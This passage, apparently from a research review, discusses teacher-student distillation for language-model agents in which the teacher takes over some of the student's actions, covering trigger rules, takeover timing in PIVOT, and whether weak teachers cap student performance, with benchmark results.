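Suppose that replacing a mistake raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, while replacing a sound action lowers it by 5 because the teacher's move doesn't fit the student's plan. Takeovers then help on average if more than one in seven replaces a mistake. Two rules that don't require a value function can meet this threshold. If the student errs on 20% of turns, taking over at random gains an average of 2 points per takeover. A trigger whose takeovers replace mistakes half the time gains 12.5.

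The margin depends on the teacher and on the student's progress. If a weaker teacher gains only 10 points when it replaces a mistake and loses 15 when it replaces a sound action, 60% of its takeovers must replace mistakes to break even. With this teacher, the trigger that was right half the time loses 2.5 points per takeover. Once the student errs on only 10% of turns, random takeovers by the stronger teacher lose 1.5 points each, which is a good reason to lower the target rate during training.

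The researchers tested whether low teacher confidence identifies mistakes, because the theorem doesn't show this. On 93 household tasks, they kept both models fixed and let the teacher replace one action before the student continued alone.

| Where the teacher replaced one action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 of 93 (14%) |
| At a random turn | 15 of 93 (16%) |
| At a turn with low teacher confidence | 24 of 93 (26%) |

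With one takeover per task, the theorem's sum has a single term, so this experiment estimates the average gain directly. The estimated gain was about 12 points for a takeover at a low-confidence turn and 2 for one at a random turn. The difference is nine tasks, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The conditions were also favourable, since the student was untrained and its teacher completed about 97% of similar tasks.

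The same correction can help one student a lot and another not at all, because the values in the theorem are the student's own. *TISD* (2026) replaced a single token at a branching point and let the student write the rest. A student with 8 billion parameters succeeded 9.9% of the time with the teacher's token and 1.7% with its own. A student with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded 1.5% of the time with either token, presumably because it couldn't make use of the better one.

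The theorem covers the assisted run, but training aims to produce a student that works alone. After training, UOPD's students completed 88.8% of household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 85.3% for ordinary distillation and 83.8% for a version with takeovers at random turns. The rate was 84.3% when the student trained on the teacher's corrections but the environment never executed them, and 80.8% when the environment executed them but the student did not train on them. Executing the corrections and training on them both seem to matter, although in rooms like those used in training, the version without execution did almost as well as the full method.

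Too much control again hurt the student's performance. On the shopping task, raising the target rate to 50% at the start and 30% at the end cut the student's average score from 82.4 to 69.9, below the 77.5 from ordinary distillation.

### Letting the student make a start

In PIVOT, Yang and colleagues have the teacher always take over at a fixed point rather than in response to a trigger. This lets them test timing by itself. The teacher writes up to 4,096 tokens, then hands control back to the student. The student also trains on a reward for correct final answers, which a program checks, and on the teacher's probabilities for its own passage.

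They trained a small student model on logic puzzles it could almost never solve. The table shows pass@8, the percentage of test puzzles the trained student solved without help in at least one of eight attempts.

| The teacher takes over | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 87.0 | 42.5 | 3.2 |
| After 512 tokens | 90.4 | 55.5 | 16.6 |
| After 1,024 tokens | 86.4 | 55.0 | 15.2 |
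| After 2,048 tokens | 87.2 | 43.5 | 14.0 |

Letting the student make a short attempt before the teacher helped worked best in all three games. This order seems to help because the teacher continues from the student's own reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the opening of an answer mostly restates the puzzle, so help is more informative later. Yang and colleagues tested this by having the teacher write the first 512 tokens as well. If the later help were all that mattered, this version should have done at least as well, but it did much worse on Minesweeper.

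One Survo puzzle, a grid in which the last number of each row and column is the sum of the others, shows how a handover can go wrong. When the teacher began the answer, it renamed the open cells with letters and solved only two of the ten before its turn ended. From there, the teacher finished the puzzle in all four attempts and the student in none. When the student wrote the first 512 tokens instead, the teacher used the student's notation and solved all ten cells, after which both models finished every time. In the first case, the value at the handover was 1 for the teacher and 0 for the student, so a rule that used the teacher's values would have rated that handover as perfect.

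Waiting too long to take over fails because it doesn't leave the student enough space to use the teacher's help. After 2,048 tokens of its own attempt and 4,096 of the teacher's, the student solved the remaining cells but ran out of space before giving its answer.

Starting from a good position isn't enough for learning either. Yang and colleagues also tested an earlier method in which the teacher writes the opening and the student, a language model, learns only from what it writes afterwards. Even with openings taken from correct solutions, the student solved 0.14% of Survo puzzles per attempt when working alone. When it also trained to imitate openings written by the teacher, it solved 59%. Without that imitation, the student practises finishing from positions it doesn't know how to reach. A TS2C student has a similar problem when it never experiences the states its teacher keeps it out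 of.

On Survo, fewer, longer takeovers worked better than more frequent, shorter ones. With the same total amount of teacher text, two takeovers per puzzle gave 50.7% success per attempt, four gave 43.5%, and eight gave 33.5%.

### Does a weak teacher set the ceiling again?

In MetaDrive, disagreement rules seemed to keep students with weak teachers near their teachers' level. The language-model methods also intervene based on disagreement, and they add distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities everywhere. A TS2C student, by contrast, moves towards its teacher's actions only where its own critic assigns them high value. Distillation could therefore keep a student near a weak teacher's level even if the teacher never took over.

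In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled a small model from a larger one on household tasks. The student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8% during training, passing the teacher's 68.9%, and then fell back to 73.7%.

Zhong and colleagues traced the rise and fall to single decisions. In one task, heating an apple, the student already gave the correct heating command a high probability but almost never went to the microwave first. Distillation raised the probability of going to the microwave from 0.01% to 87%, and the student began to succeed. But the teacher gave the heating command a probability of only 7.6%, so distillation also lowered the student's probability for that command, from 82% to 58%. At each token, the training signal lowers the probability of anything the student considers more likely than the teacher does, whether or not it led to success. Early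 in training, the gains on weak decisions come faster than the losses on strong ones, but later the losses dominate.

A disagreement trigger targets actions like the heating command. If the teacher replaces the command before it is executed, the run contains no evidence that it would have worked. Such takeovers would probably lower the peak as well as speed up the decline.

Knowing only whether each run succeeded can be enough to prevent the decline. With just that information, Zhong and colleagues switched off the teacher's correction in successful runs for actions that the student rated more highly than the teacher did, and kept the probability of those actions from falling too low. Final success rates were up to 15.2 points higher than with ordinary distillation and up to 20 points higher than the teacher's. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student trained with a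 modified form of distillation also outperformed its teacher, scoring 76.1% against 73.8%, while ordinary distillation produced a student that scored below the teacher.

A teacher can evidently limit a student by being too weak or by reasoning too differently from it. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, trained copies of one student with different teachers on programming problems. A teacher that was an improved version of the student raised the student's score from 7.1 to 13.6 out of 100, while two stronger models that assigned lower probability to the student's reasoning reduced it to below 4. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found the strongest of four teachers the least effective, but students of the weaker teachers improved quickly and then plateaued.

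PIVOT seems to contradict this, because a much larger teacher raised the student's success per attempt on Minesweeper from 19% to 40%. The results may differ because PIVOT's student also learns from correct answers and its teacher continues the student's own work, which should make a large gap between the models easier to bridge.

The student's own range is a second ceiling. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that after distillation, the student never did better in a single attempt than it had in the best of many attempts before. Distillation mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. PIVOT exceeded that ceiling on Survo, where the student went from solving 0.4% of puzzles in eight attempts to solving 73% in one. Takeovers don't explain all of that gain, since a method that combined rewards with the teacher's corrections, without any takeovers, reached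 42%.

MAESTRO and UOPD don't show whether their triggers once again keep students from surpassing their teachers, because both used teachers much stronger than their students. UOPD's students scored below their teachers on every household and shopping test. Such a limit would produce that result, but we'd also expect it from a small model that hasn't yet reached its teacher's level. AGSA's students surpassed weak teachers, but its trigger compares learned values and its students never imitate the teacher, so that result may not apply to MAESTRO or UOPD.

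One could test this directly by giving UOPD a teacher that reliably fails at some kinds of task the student can learn. The test would compare takeovers triggered by low confidence with takeovers at random turns, keeping the training signal the same. If the low-confidence trigger again limits the student to the teacher's performance, the student should do worse with that trigger than with random takeovers, specifically on those tasks.
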